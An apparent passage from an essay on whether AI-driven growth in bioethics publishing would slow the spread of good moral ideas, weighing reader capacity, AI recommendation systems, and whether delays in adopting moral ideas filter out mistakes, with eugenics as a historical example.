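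The seven leading bioethics journals publish about 700 texts a year, and a bioethicist who reads ten a week can get through most of them. If AI raised the total to 70,000, the same person would read less than 1 percent. Summaries that let them cover ten times as many texts would raise their share to only about 7 percent. Readers with too much to choose from may fall back on famous older papers, as Chu and Evans think scientists do in large fields, so the extra work could make it harder for a good new idea to spread.

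AI systems could also read the papers and recommend the best ones. This would save more time than summaries, but readers would depend on the systems' judgement of moral arguments, which nobody has a reliable way to test. If many readers used the same system, they could all miss a good paper that it failed to recommend.

### Whether slow uptake filters out mistakes

Taking up moral ideas slowly may protect people from bad ones. Nobody can quickly check a moral conclusion, so a delay gives critics time to find mistakes and early adopters time to discover bad consequences. This protection is more valuable if AI can write persuasive arguments for false conclusions as easily as for true ones.

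But a delay filters out mistakes only if it holds back bad ideas more than good ones. Suppose 20 of 100 new moral proposals are right. If thirty years of criticism discredit 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones, 32 wrong and 18 right proposals survive, so the share that is right rises from 20 to 36 percent. If the delay comes from habit or self-interest and affects all proposals equally, the share stays at 20 percent and people get the good ideas thirty years late.

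History gives little reason to think that bad moral ideas spread more slowly than good ones. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human population through selective breeding. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law only 24 years later, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. After Wollstonecraft's book was published, English wives waited more than three times as long to gain control of their own earnings.

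The study of eminent scientists also suggests that some delays keep out good work. The increase in papers after the scientists died was largest among the most-cited papers. If their presence had mainly discouraged poor research, the increase should have been mostly in papers that hardly anyone cited. Citations are some evidence that other researchers found a paper useful, though they don't show that it is right.

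The delays most worth keeping are therefore those in which people criticise an idea or try it out on a small scale. AI could speed up the criticism without making it less thorough, for example by searching for objections before anyone acts on a proposal. Trials are harder to speed up, and they matter most when a mistake would be permanent. Someone who gives up meat because of a bad argument can start eating it again, but most of the people whom American states sterilised could not have children afterwards.
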